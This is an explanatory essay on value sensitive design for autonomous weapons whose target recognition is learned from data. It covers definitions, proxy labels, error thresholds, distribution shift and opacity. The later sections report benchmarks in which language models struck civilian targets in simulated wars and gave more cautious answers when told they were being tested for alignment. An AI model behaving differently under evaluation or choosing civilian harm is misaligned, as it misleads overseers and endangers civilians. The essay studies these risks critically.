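# Value sensitive design for autonomous weapons systems with learned components

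## What are autonomous weapons, learned components and value sensitive design?

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once it is activated. Value sensitive design (VSD) is a method for building moral values, such as safety or privacy, into a technology while engineers are still designing it. Since about 2017, some philosophers and engineers have proposed using VSD on autonomous weapons. The method is harder to apply to learned components, the parts of a weapon whose behaviour comes from training on data. Engineers do not write this behaviour out as rules, so they cannot build a value into it the way they would fit a safety catch to a rifle. It is an open question how much of the method still applies to weapons with such components.

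### Weapons that select and attack

Most definitions of autonomous weapons are based on a weapon's critical functions, which are selecting and attacking targets. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, explains how these weapons work in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure properties such as heat, shape, speed or radar signature. When the readings match a "target profile", a general description of a kind of target, the weapon applies force. The person who activated it does not choose the specific object it strikes, and will probably not know in advance exactly when or where it will strike.

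Such weapons have long existed. Landmines meet the definition, and so does the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that defends ships against missiles and entered service in 1980. Sari (2026) records that the Phalanx runs the whole engagement without operator input, from searching for targets to checking whether it has destroyed them. Apart from mines, armed forces have mostly limited such weapons to use against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and with an operator watching who can call off the attack. The ICRC worries that these limits are loosening as militaries develop weapons that search for a wider range of targets.

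Under this definition, a drone that navigates by itself is not an autonomous weapon if a person picks its targets. The definition also excludes missiles that lock on to a target someone has already chosen and software that only advises a human decision-maker.

Definitions differ partly because people want them for different purposes. The US Department of Defense uses nearly the same test as the ICRC and adds that a weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator can override it. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view and contrast it with "demanding" views that require something closer to intelligence. British military doctrine of 2017, since replaced, reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that understand higher-level intent. Under that definition, the government could say that it had no autonomous weapons and planned none, regardless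 of its missiles' capabilities.

Some demanding views include learning in the definition of an autonomous weapon. The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed in 2022 that an autonomous weapon is an artificial agent able to change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal, and perhaps also the rules by which it changes them. Lundgren and Wood object that this would make autonomous weapons unlawful by definition, because nobody could adequately test a weapon that rewrites its own program in the field. Their objection seems right for any definition that requires learning in the field, but it is less fair to Taddeo and Blanchard, whose wording permits such learning without requiring it. Almost any machine with a memory changes its internal states. Still, it is good practical advice to define the weapon by what it does and to treat learning as a further fact about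 how it does it.

States have taken a position close to the standard view. A United Nations group of governmental experts has been working on the subject under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. Those parties agreed on the basic elements of a definition of lethal autonomous weapons on 4 September 2026, according to Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026). As Lundgren and Wood quote it, the text covers any system that can find, choose and attack a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without an operator stepping in. They find this too broad, since a weapon built only to shoot down missiles can kill people with falling debris. The ICRC, by contrast, called the draft definition workable and urged states not to narrow it in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written the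 month before the agreement.

The group's *Rolling Text* (2025), an earlier draft of the UN text, counts a system as an autonomous weapon even when a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. This rules out an argument a manufacturer might make, that a human selects the target by deciding in general terms what the weapon may attack. Someone always makes that general decision. The chair made a finer distinction in a statement before the adoption, recorded in an automatic United Nations transcript. If the people planning an attack have themselves picked out a particular formation, they have determined a specific group of targets, but if they name only a class of targets and the system works out which objects within it to attack, the system is covered.

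### Autonomy without learning, and learning without autonomy

A learned component is a part of the system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by engineers. One example is an image classifier, a program that assigns labels to pictures. To build one, engineers collect pictures that people have labelled as tanks, lorries or tractors. They run the pictures through a program that contains a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, and an algorithm alters the parameters step by step until the program's labels mostly agree with the human ones. The result is a set of numbers that sorts those pictures well but contains no written definition of a tank.

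Reinforcement learning trains a program without labelled pictures. The program acts, usually in a simulator, and receives a score for the outcome. The algorithm then adjusts the parameters towards behaviour that scores higher. Engineers write the scoring rule, but training determines how the program achieves a high score.

A weapon can be autonomous without learned components. A mine has no software to train, and the ICRC points out that air-defence systems generally run on simple rules. A remotely piloted aircraft may use a trained program to navigate while a person chooses every target, so it has a learned component without being an autonomous weapon. Many military systems with learned components are not weapons. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes MetaConstellation, a product of the American software company Palantir that uses trained vision models to find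 and track vehicles in satellite images and other data. Its output may well contribute to a strike, but people and other machines carry out the strike.

Public information about which function of a weapon is learned is thin. Much of it is secret, and manufacturers like to advertise "AI" without saying what it does. Two cases are clearer than most:

- The Cheongeom is an anti-tank missile from the South Korean firm Hanwha Aerospace. Its learned function is capturing the target. A 2022 report that Wood and colleagues quote says that the missile can capture fixed targets in an emergency without the operator, using deep learning (training of a many-layered network) on more than 800,000 image frames.
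- Centaur is air-combat software from the German firm Helsing. Its learned function is fighting another aircraft. By the company's account, Centaur took full control of a Saab Gripen E fighter in a test against a second Gripen with a human pilot, after reinforcement learning in simulated combat. A person on board supervised.

Neither Cheongeom nor Centaur is a clear example of a learned autonomous weapon. The Cheongeom missile meets the ICRC's definition if it finds the tank itself, but not if it only tracks a tank the soldier has already chosen. Centaur's flight was a supervised trial, and the account of it comes from its maker. Still, the two cases show that developers are now using machine learning for the most important functions, not only for navigation or maintenance.

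Wood and colleagues also ask whether the Cheongeom's training was enough. At the frame rate of cinema film, 800,000 frames are a little over nine hours of footage. That sounds like very little for a weapon that kills vehicle crews, though I would not put much weight on the conversion.

The number of images alone does not show whether Hanwha had 800,000 well-chosen stills covering a great variety of vehicles, weather and terrain, or nine hours of continuous film repeating the same few scenes.

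### Value sensitive design

Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn began to develop VSD in the early 1990s in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. They and their colleagues used "value" to mean something that a person or group considers important in life. Their lists of values include human welfare, privacy, freedom from bias, autonomy and accountability. Designers have since applied the method to energy systems, care robots and artificial intelligence.

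Value sensitive design assumes that technology is not morally neutral. Friedman and Kahn held that designers put values into a product whether they mean to or not, because each design makes some uses easy and others hard. Others hold that a tool is neither good nor bad and only its use has moral value, a view popularly expressed as "guns don't kill people, people kill people". If Friedman and Kahn are right, it is better to choose the values deliberately and early, while the design is still easy to change.

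VSD does this through three kinds of investigation. In the conceptual investigation, designers ask which values are at stake, whose they are, and what to do when they conflict. In the empirical investigation, they use interviews, observation or measurement to find out what people value in practice and how they use the product. In the technical investigation, they examine how an existing mechanism helps or hinders a value, or devise a new one that supports it. The order is not fixed, and a team often returns to the conceptual investigation after a technical result, for instance when two values that seemed compatible turn out to need opposite mechanisms.

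Friedman and Kahn also expanded the group of people designers must consider. It includes direct stakeholders, who use or operate the technology, and indirect stakeholders, who are affected by it without using it. Designers tend to forget the second group, which includes almost all the people who stand to lose most from a badly designed weapon.

The safety catch on a rifle is an example of a value built into a design. On the American M16, the lever that selects single shots or automatic fire also has a "safe" position, and the trigger does nothing while the lever is there. Glock pistols instead have a small blade in the trigger that the finger must press along with it. Both mechanisms serve safety by preventing accidental shots. The M16's lever delays the first shot by a moment, while the Glock's blade avoids that delay but protects less against a careless finger. The quicker weapon may be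 safer for a soldier under attack, but it is not safer for the person in front of it. A designer asked to make a weapon safe therefore needs to know whose safety is meant.

Philosophers of technology call a value like the rifle's safety an embodied value because the designers aimed for it and the design promotes it when the rifle is used properly. The catch is also an easy case because an armourer can take the rifle apart, see why the catch works, and expect it to work the same way next year.

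To get from a word like "safety" to a piece of metal, designers can use a values hierarchy, a scheme that the Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel worked out. It has three levels. At the top stands the value. Below it come norms, which say what respect for the value demands in this setting, and at the bottom come design requirements that a test can confirm or refute. For the rifle, a simple chain would run as follows:

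| Level | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Value | Safety of the user and bystanders |
| Norm | The rifle must not fire unless the user intends it to |
| Design requirement | With the catch on, the rifle does not fire when dropped from a stated height onto concrete |

Each level of the table makes the level above it more specific and gives the reason for the level below it. The drop test serves the norm, which in turn serves safety. Moving between levels in either direction takes judgement as well as logic. A different team could accept the same value but write other norms, or decide that a drop test captures too little of what "unless the user intends it" means. The hierarchy is useful because it lets others see and dispute these choices.

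Umbrello (2019), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, made an early case for applying VSD to autonomous weapons. He proposed deriving design requirements from the laws of war and from rules of engagement, the orders that specify when soldiers may use force. This approach is attractive because states have already agreed on much of the law and designers need not first settle which moral theory is true. But Umbrello only identifies the need to translate proportionality into technical requirements and does not show how to do it. He also considers mainly military stakeholders, which is hard to reconcile with VSD's emphasis on indirect stakeholders.

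### Distinction, proportionality and an example drone

Two duties from the laws of war, distinction and proportionality, recur throughout the debate. Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. Wounded or surrendering soldiers are also protected. Some objects, such as tanks and warships, are military objectives by nature. Others become military objectives only through their location, purpose or use. For example, a civilian lorry that an army borrows to carry troops is a lawful target while it does so, and is normally a civilian object again afterwards. Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates.

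Both duties fall on people, and an autonomous weapon changes when those people must make their judgments. On the ICRC's reading, a commander must judge when activating the weapon whether every strike it might make would be lawful, across the whole area and period in which it is active. States and lawyers disagree about exactly when an "attack" with such a weapon begins, but whatever the answer, no person looks at the particular target after activation.

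In a hypothetical example, a commander releases a drone over a bounded area for two hours. The drone may attack whatever its image classifier labels an armoured military vehicle, without anyone approving each strike. It is an autonomous weapon system on the standard view, and also under the UN chair's reading, because the commander has named a class of targets and the drone finds the members. The classifier is the drone's learned component and is part of a critical function. People disagree about whether a commander who releases such a drone keeps meaningful human control, which is control sufficient for moral and legal responsibility.

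The drone is a fairly favourable case for defenders of autonomous weapons. It does not target people, its area and time are limited, and armoured military vehicles are usually military objectives by nature. Even so, the classifier's label may not match the target's legal status. The classifier may mistake a large farm machine for a troop carrier. It may also correctly recognise an armoured vehicle that is a military ambulance, which the law protects, or a tank whose crew is trying to surrender. The label is even less adequate for judging proportionality, because it is the same whether the vehicle stands in an empty field or beside a full apartment block, and it includes no estimate of the military advantage of destroying the vehicle.

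A values hierarchy for the drone would start with the protection of civilians, followed by distinction and proportionality as norms. Some of its requirements would be like the rifle's. Engineers can write the boundary and the two-hour limit as ordinary rules and test whether the drone follows them. They can't write such a rule for the classifier. The closest they can get is a limit on the share of civilian vehicles in a chosen set of test pictures that the classifier may label as military.

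## Why is it hard to write values into a component that learns?

Engineers choose a classifier's training data and how to score its answers, but they do not choose the rule the finished classifier uses to tell one vehicle from another. They settle instead for a limit on wrong labels in a set of test pictures, which is a poor substitute for a rule.

### What engineers choose and what they get

Each training picture for the example drone's classifier is labelled "military" or "other". For each picture, the classifier gives a number between 0 and 1, which engineers read as the probability that the vehicle is military. To steer the training, they choose an error measure, called a loss. A common choice is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. The loss is about 0.01 if *p* is 0.99 and about 4.6 if *p* is 0.01. A confident mistake gives a much larger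 loss than a hesitant one.

At each step, the training algorithm calculates whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the average loss, and shifts the parameter in the direction that lowers it. After training, the engineers test the classifier on images they held back. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) describes the usual practice of randomly splitting one dataset into training and test sets.

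Engineers can express a value only indirectly, through the data, the labels and the loss. Suppose a classifier learns to tell tanks from tractors using a collection of pictures in which every tank stands on churned mud and every tractor on grass. A rule about turrets and a rule about mud would give the same answers on every picture and so have the same loss. Testing the classifier on held-back pictures from the same collection would not show which rule it had learned.

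Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, used MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten types of military vehicle. A network trained on whole images named the right vehicle 99.1% of the time. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and trained another network on the thin frame of ground that remained. That network was still right 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

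That result shows only that the ground contains enough information to tell the vehicles apart. A network trained on whole images might still not use it. Better evidence comes from a newer dataset of 40 types of civilian vehicle. Shaya trained networks on two simple scenes and tested them on three cluttered ones. Accuracy was 22.8% with whole images and 30.8% with images showing only the vehicle, which suggests that the networks trained on whole images were using the background.

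*Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles* (Umbrello and van de Poel, 2021) illustrates the same difficulty with an imaginary tax office. The office trains a neural network to pick out tax returns that deserve extra scrutiny, using inputs such as the amount owed, past suspicions, age and home address. Its designers want the network to be free from bias. Under traditional VSD, the obvious design requirement is to leave out ethnicity. But the designers must also leave out the postcode, because it can stand in for ethnicity. They must also check that the training data are representative and that the officials whose decisions the network imitates were not prejudiced.

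Even then, the network may behave as if it followed a biased rule that nobody wrote and that no single input contains. Umbrello and van de Poel call such bias emergent, because it is an unforeseen result of learning, and opaque, because inspecting the network may not reveal it. "Emergent bias" has an older meaning in VSD. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum used it for bias that appears in use, for instance because the users are not the people the designers expected (Simon, Wong and Rieder, 2020, *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach*). The tax office's bias may not be emergent in this older sense, because it could already be present when the system is delivered.

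The tax office example is invented, so it shows that such bias is possible but not how common it is. Shaya's experiment measured a similar effect, with the ground in the role of the postcode. Deleting the ground helped, but accuracy in new scenes was still less than a third. Umbrello and van de Poel suggest having the tax office's algorithm optimise for fairness as well as for the number of frauds it detects, which would make a biased result less likely. The drone's engineers could likewise add a penalty for labelling civilian vehicles as military, but they would first have to decide which vehicles count as civilian and how large the penalty should be.

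### A label that stands in for the law

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) sets out the legal test for a military objective in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty. The object must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage. A photograph cannot show that advantage, so the people who label the drone's training pictures record the type of vehicle instead. Their label, "military vehicle", is a proxy for the legal test. Simon and colleagues report that the legal literature on algorithmic bias treats this choice of what a system should predict as a subjective one that can put whole groups at a disadvantage.

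The proxy is fairly good for armoured vehicles but much worse for a lorry or a house that becomes a military objective only through its purpose or use. According to the ICRC, that status depends on "nuanced, context-dependent cues ill-suited to generalized target profiles". In an earlier position paper, the ICRC (2022) suggested limiting autonomous weapons to objects that are military objectives by nature. This would narrow the gap between label and law but not close it, because a label could still miss that a vehicle is a military ambulance or that its crew is surrendering. Engineers could add labels for red crosses and white flags if they found enough pictures of them, but they could not label facts that the pictures don't show.

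Proxies are even worse when the target is a person. *Targeting people* (2019), by the British disarmament group Article 36, argues that detecting a firearm does not make the person holding it a valid target, even when combined with data on clothing, gestures, height and location. A background paper on bias in military AI from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2024) mentions the assumption that men of a certain age in a certain place are lawful targets. If analysts labelled training pictures on that assumption, the classifier would reproduce it, and a test against the same labels would count the resulting errors as correct. *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (Bruun and Bo, 2025) warns that bias can affect compliance with distinction and proportionality, and especially with the duty to take precautions to spare civilians.

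Even a label that matched the law perfectly could leave out something morally important. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) retells a story from the former US soldier Paul Scharre. A young Afghan girl herding goats circled Scharre's sniper team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. The soldiers did not target her, although an autonomous weapon might lawfully have done so. A classifier trained on data labelled by legal status would learn nothing about why they held back.

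### When every mistake counts the same

Suppose that the drone's classifier flags 98% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of others. It would pass a test that allowed it to mislabel one civilian vehicle in fifty. But the probability that a flagged vehicle is military depends on where the commander sends the drone. The table shows how the classifier would label 10,000 vehicles in two areas.

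| | 1 vehicle in 100 is military | Half the vehicles are military |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Military vehicles | 100 | 5,000 |
| Military vehicles flagged | 98 | 4,900 |
| Other vehicles flagged | 198 | 100 |
| Share of flagged vehicles that are military | about 33% | 98% |

The classifier makes errors at the same rates in both areas, yet in the first area two out of three flagged vehicles are not military. For 98% of flagged vehicles there to be military, engineers improving the classifier alone would have to cut its wrong flags a hundredfold, from 2% to about 0.02%. A commander can get the same result by choosing an area where half the traffic is military. The calculation also makes the classifier look slightly better than it is, because it assumes that wrong flags are spread evenly over all other vehicles. In practice, most would probably fall on tractors and diggers, so the people who drive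 them would be most affected.

None of this shows up in overall accuracy. The classifier labels about 98% of the vehicles in the first area correctly, but one that never flagged anything would label about 99% correctly. Engineers who looked only at average error would prefer the classifier that finds no tanks, because a missed tank and a bombed tractor each count as one mistake.

Engineers can give the two mistakes different weights. If a missed target has a weight of 1, a mistaken attack has a weight of 99, and *p* is the probability that the vehicle is a correct target, then attacking has an expected loss of 99(1 − *p*) and holding fire has an expected loss of *p*. Attacking has the lower expected loss only when *p* is greater than 0.99. Giving a mistaken attack a weight of 9 would lower this threshold to 0.9, and a weight of 999 would raise it to 0.999. At a threshold of 0.99, a flag alone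 would not justify an attack in either area of the table, because the higher of the two probabilities is only 98%.

The threshold of 0.99 is a value judgement, though it looks like a technical setting, because it depends on the weight of 99. No number of training pictures can show that this weight is right. The weight is the number of missed targets worth accepting to avoid one mistaken attack, and a soldier facing the tanks may choose a different number from a farmer living among them. A single weight also treats a mistaken attack on a tractor with one driver the same as one on a bus with forty passengers.

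Some people reject this kind of weighing altogether. Distinction prohibits attacking civilians, and they object that a weight would allow it whenever the military benefit was large enough. With a threshold of 0.99, the drone's users accept in advance that up to one attack in a hundred may hit something it should not. If civilians have a right not to be attacked, that is unacceptable no matter how many tanks the drone would miss under a stricter threshold. Proportionality does require commanders to balance civilian harm against military advantage, but only once they have a lawful target.

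Defenders of weighing can reply that soldiers are never certain either. Anyone who allows an attack accepts some risk of error, and writing that risk down as a number at least lets other people dispute it. This reply answers the demand for certainty better than the complaint about rights, because a soldier who tries to verify a target and gets it wrong has not agreed beforehand to a rate of wrongful attacks.

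Devitt proposes that an autonomous system could act on probable beliefs in low-risk tasks such as navigation, but would need knowledge before using lethal force. For Devitt, knowledge requires a belief that is true because a competent process produced it. The system must also assess how it came to that belief, with appropriate human input. This standard is stricter than a probability threshold, but someone must still decide how reliable a process has to be to count as competent.

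Armed forces already put numbers on civilian deaths. Drinkall, citing research by the legal scholar Gregory McNeal, reports that during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a strike expected to kill 30 civilians was classed as high in collateral damage and needed approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President. A person therefore decided the hard cases, whereas the drone would use the number to decide them itself.

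Weighting also fails if the classifier's probabilities are wrong. A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 99% of the vehicles it gives a 0.99 probability of being military really are. Suppose the drone attacks only when its classifier gives a vehicle a 0.995 probability of being military, but only 90% of those vehicles are. Each attack then has an expected loss of 9.9, against 0.9 for holding fire, so the drone makes the worse choice every time despite its cautious rule.

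### Conditions that the training did not cover

Confidence is most likely to mislead under distribution shift, when the conditions of use differ from those of training or testing. The two areas in the table differ only in their share of military vehicles, but real areas also differ in terrain, season, camera angle and the kinds of vehicle on the road. They also keep changing after a state has approved the weapon.

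The effect can be large. Shaya's networks that scored 22.8% in new scenes had scored 96.8% on held-back images from the scenes they trained on. Accuracy also fell as the radar's downward viewing angle moved further from the angles used in training. With the amount of training data fixed, accuracy averaged 57% when the test angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help. Nor did starting from a network already trained on about 180,000 radar images, which reached only 16.8% in the new scenes.

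The random split into training and test data, which most engineers rely on, would have shown 96.8% and not revealed the problem. The same risk applies to the example drone, but the figures do not, because telling 40 models of civilian vehicle apart is harder than telling tanks from tractors, and the drone uses pictures, not radar.

In another experiment, Shaya trained networks on images of 30 vehicle types at two angles and the other ten at only one, then tested them on all 40 types at the second angle. When the angles were 45 degrees apart, the networks correctly identified only 9.0% of the images of the ten types and mislabeled 89.5% as one of the other 30. They correctly identified 68.6% of the images of those 30 types, so a user might well have thought them competent at that angle. Shaya calls the errors confident misidentifications, but the results include only the networks' labels,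 not their confidence. A classifier whose only labels are "military" and "other" likewise cannot indicate that a vehicle is unlike anything in its training data.

Shaya suggests a simple safeguard. A radar system can measure its viewing angle, compare it with the angles in its training data, and pass the case to an analyst when the gap is large. The example drone has no analyst, but it could hold fire. Engineers can write and test such a rule, but it works only for differences that they have thought of and can measure, and the viewing angle is an unusually easy one.

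### Components that can read the law

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that answers in words. Its users can give it the law itself, which might seem to avoid the problem of proxy labels. Language models also do well in exams on the law. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. GPT-4o answered 95.4% correctly and Gemini 2.5 answered 94.1%.

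Drinkall's benchmark tested how such models act in a fictional air war. It consisted of 90 simulations, 30 each for GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. In each, one model played all six countries for 14 turns. Every turn, the model could pick up to three actions per country from a list of 30. The list included five strikes on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as ports and power stations, and five on plainly civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps.

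| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Average civilian strikes per simulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | about a third | 1.50 |
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 |

Civilian strikes also became more common as the wars went on. They occurred in 2.5% of the first four turns and in 25.3% of the last five.

The percentages make such strikes look more frequent than they were. The six countries in a simulation could together choose up to 252 actions, so even LLaMA-3.1 rarely picked a civilian target. Half the actions on the list were strikes, which Drinkall admits may have encouraged aggression, and no human players took part for comparison. In the published instructions, Drinkall asked the models to act as if human lives were at stake but did not mention the laws of war. Drinkall's estimates of civilian deaths from each strike are less reliable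 than the strike counts, because the paper lists a refugee camp's value as 86 in the main text and 64 in the appendix. The benchmark is still good evidence that a model can know a rule and not apply it unprompted, since GPT-4o passed the examination with 95.4% but bombed civilian targets in a third of its simulated wars.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro complied with the law in 85% to 92% of the cases where a legal constraint applied. Three small models that can run on a laptop complied in 31% to 38.5%, and compressing them to use less memory reduced this to between 7.5% and 14.5%. The small models are more relevant to a drone that must run its model on board because an enemy may jam its radio link. Three of the nine models also did the scoring, using checklists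 from experts in military law, so the exact figures warrant caution.

A good score may also depend on telling the model that it is being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 recent models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each model judged 32 combinations of factors, such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims, ten times with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" and ten times without it. Adding the sentence lowered average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, while civilian victims had the largest influence on 12 with it. The questions were about starting wars, not choosing targets, but the results suggest that a tester can cause a kind of distribution shift just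 by announcing the test.

### Can hand-written rules do better?

Engineers who favour learned components can rightly object that nobody has written distinction down as a set of rules either. "Excessive" harm has no agreed formula, and a programmer who tried to define a tank by its length, height and heat would include some farm machines and exclude some tanks. Engineers train components largely because people are bad at writing such definitions. The ICRC's doubts about target profiles apply to hand-written profiles as much as to learned ones.

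Written rules work where the task is narrow. Devitt gives the example of the Phalanx, the ship's gun that shoots down missiles. Its criteria include whether the object is approaching, whether it could manoeuvre to hit the ship, and whether its speed is between a minimum and a maximum. Devitt considers this safe because only an offensive weapon could meet the criteria. That seems too strong, since a friendly aircraft might meet all three. If one did, engineers could find the criterion that let it through and change it. They could also explain the purpose of the change, which is the link between norm and design requirement that a values hierarchy needs. With a learned classifier, they would add pictures, retrain it and test whether the error had gone, and the retraining might also change how it classifies other vehicles.

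Some researchers want to combine written rules with learning. *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* proposes a hybrid that links the legal tests for an attack in one framework and uses both written knowledge and learning from data. It gives two reasons: the battlefield is too complex and changeable for written rules alone, and the law requires decisions that people can predict and account for. For the example drone, a written rule could forbid any attack on an ambulance, however confident the classifier is that the vehicle is military. The drone could obey this rule and still destroy an ambulance that its learned component had mistaken for a troop carrier.

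Joshua Hughes, who studied the question as a doctoral candidate in law at Lancaster University, accepts that deep learning could lawfully recognise targets in some very narrow circumstances. But he concludes that fully autonomous weapons should not use it this way unless it can take account of the context of an attack and people can obtain explanations of its output. The objection about hand-written rules does not defeat this conclusion, because if neither rules nor training can capture the distinction between civilians and combatants in a crowded town, that is a reason not to use the drone there.

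## What does opacity hide, and from whom?

Hughes wants people to be able to obtain explanations of a learned component's output, which raises the question of who needs them and why. Suppose the example drone destroys a combine harvester. An engineer at the manufacturer might discover that the classifier reacted to the long unloading pipe, which resembles a gun barrel, but the commander who released the drone probably could not discover this. Opacity is a particular person's inability to understand why a system produces its outputs, so the same drone can be opaque to the commander and less so to the engineer.

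Wood and Rebera distinguish opacity in practice from opacity in principle in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026). A system is opaque in practice when people could understand it but lack the training or the time. For instance, the manufacturer may retrain a classifier every few weeks, faster than anyone can examine it. A system is opaque in principle when nobody can understand it, perhaps because its internal layers have no identifiable meaning. Wood and Rebera think that nearly all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways.

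Learned models are opaque partly because they have so many inputs. In *Algorithmic fog of war*, Kwik and Van Engers (2021) point out that nobody can visualise a function of 17 variables. A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels gives a classifier about 150,000. Kwik and Van Engers add that a whole system can be opaque even if engineers understand each model in it. For example, a drone's navigation software determines the angle from which its camera views a vehicle, so an odd flight path could cause the classifier to mislabel the vehicle.

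### What each person needs to know

Several people have to make decisions about the drone, at different times and with different information.

| Person | Decision | What the person needs to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Designer | Whether to change the classifier | Which features of a picture affect the label, and when they mislead |
| Legal reviewer | Whether the state may use the drone, and on what conditions | How reliably it tells targets from other objects, and where it fails |
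| Commander | Whether to release it here and now | What it will probably attack in this area, and with what harm to civilians |
| Operator, if there is a radio link | Whether to call off an attack | What the drone is about to strike, and whether it is working normally |
| Investigator | What went wrong and who is responsible | Why it attacked, and who could have foreseen it |

The designer needs the most detail. Kwik and Van Engers compare this need to an exam in which students must show their reasoning, because a right answer alone does not prove they understood the question. The reviewer, who relies largely on testing before approval, can manage with less. The law does not require a weapon to be perfectly accurate, and a reviewer can approve one for only some conditions.

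Commanders need to forecast the harm from an attack, because proportionality concerns the harm it "may be expected" to cause. They have neither the time nor the expertise to audit a network when lives are at stake. Kwik and Van Engers think it would probably be enough for commanders to know how the surroundings and their own instructions affect the weapon's behaviour. Someone has to find this out beforehand and tell them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. A main cause was that its developers had paid too little attention to finding its weaknesses, so its operators did not know about them. A weapon with no learned component can therefore still be opaque to its users, because nobody has given them the relevant information.

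The investigator may have the hardest task, since some weapons destroy themselves on impact. Opacity can also make it hard to hold anyone responsible. The International Criminal Court generally requires that the accused knew the result would occur "in the ordinary course of events", and a commander who did not understand the weapon can deny having known. Kwik and Van Engers give the example of Michael Coscia, an American trader convicted of manipulating markets with an algorithm. The court relied heavily on testimony that Coscia had asked for a program that would do this. If the algorithm had been told only to maximise profit and had learned to manipulate markets by itself, prosecutors would have had no such request to prove. The same difficulty affects the tracing condition of meaningful human control, which requires that a weapon's actions lead back to a person who understands it.

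### Explaining, understanding and predicting

Debates about military AI often use "transparency" to mean several different things. The paper *Through a Glass, Darkly* lists explainability, interpretability, understandability, predictability and reliability. In *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, reduces the matter to two demands: AI should do what people expect, and for reasons they can understand.

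The second demand involves three tasks, and people can succeed at one and fail at the others. Explaining one output means saying why the classifier labelled a particular harvester as military. Understanding the mechanism means knowing how the classifier arrives at labels in general. Predicting performance means estimating how often it will be wrong, and about what.

The drone's behavior could be predictable on average but unexplained in a given case. In the earlier example, where half of an area's 10,000 vehicles are military, the commander can expect about 100 wrong flags. If the errors are independent, the number will fall between 80 and 120 about 95% of the time, but the commander still does not know which vehicles the drone will wrongly flag, or why. The errors may also not be independent. If every farmer in the area drives the same model of harvester, there could be far more wrong flags,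 or far fewer.

A weapon can be easy to understand and still have unpredictable effects. A landmine's pressure plate is simple, and an investigator can explain why the mine exploded, but the soldier who lays it cannot know who will step on it. A drone with one hand-written rule, to attack any vehicle above a certain length and temperature, would be similar. Its commander would know the rule but not how many civilian lorries on an unfamiliar road met it.

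Understanding how a classifier works can still help engineers predict its behavior. If they learn that it relies on mud around the vehicle, they can predict that it will do badly in a dry summer without testing it in one.

### What Article 36 asks of the user

*'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, a paper by the disarmament group Article 36, treats opacity as a barrier to the user's understanding, and therefore to predicting outcomes and holding people accountable for them. It proposes "explicability", an ethical principle that the inner workings of a technology should be intelligible so that people can answer for its use. Civilian law already sets requirements of this kind for systems and for how organisations respond to people harmed by automated data processing. A similar rule for weapons would prohibit some of them and provide a standard for weapon reviews.

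Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021), in *Article 36 Podcast episode 5*, describe a more practical test. Before using a weapon, users must be able to explain which external conditions will trigger it to apply force, though they need not understand every line of its code. Someone firing an anti-radiation missile can do this, because the missile homes in on the kind of radio signals that radars emit. The example drone's commander could say only that it attacks things that look like tanks, without knowing what counts as looking like one. Richard Moyes, the group's managing director, says that such learned target profiles "might be considered" unacceptable. Elizabeth Minor goes further and wants a ban on systems that their operators cannot effectively understand.

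Their reason is partly moral. An army can always name an officer to take the blame, but that officer may not have been at fault if he or she could not have understood what the weapon would do.

The test needs support from other rules, because a landmine passes it easily. Article 36 also calls for limits on the time and place of use. It is harder to decide whether a test record can count as an explanation. Suppose the commander knows that the classifier flagged 96% of tanks, 11% of combine harvesters and almost no buses. This record describes the triggers as real objects, which may be more useful for planning than a list of visual features. But if nobody tested fire engines, the commander can't tell from the record how often the classifier would flag them.

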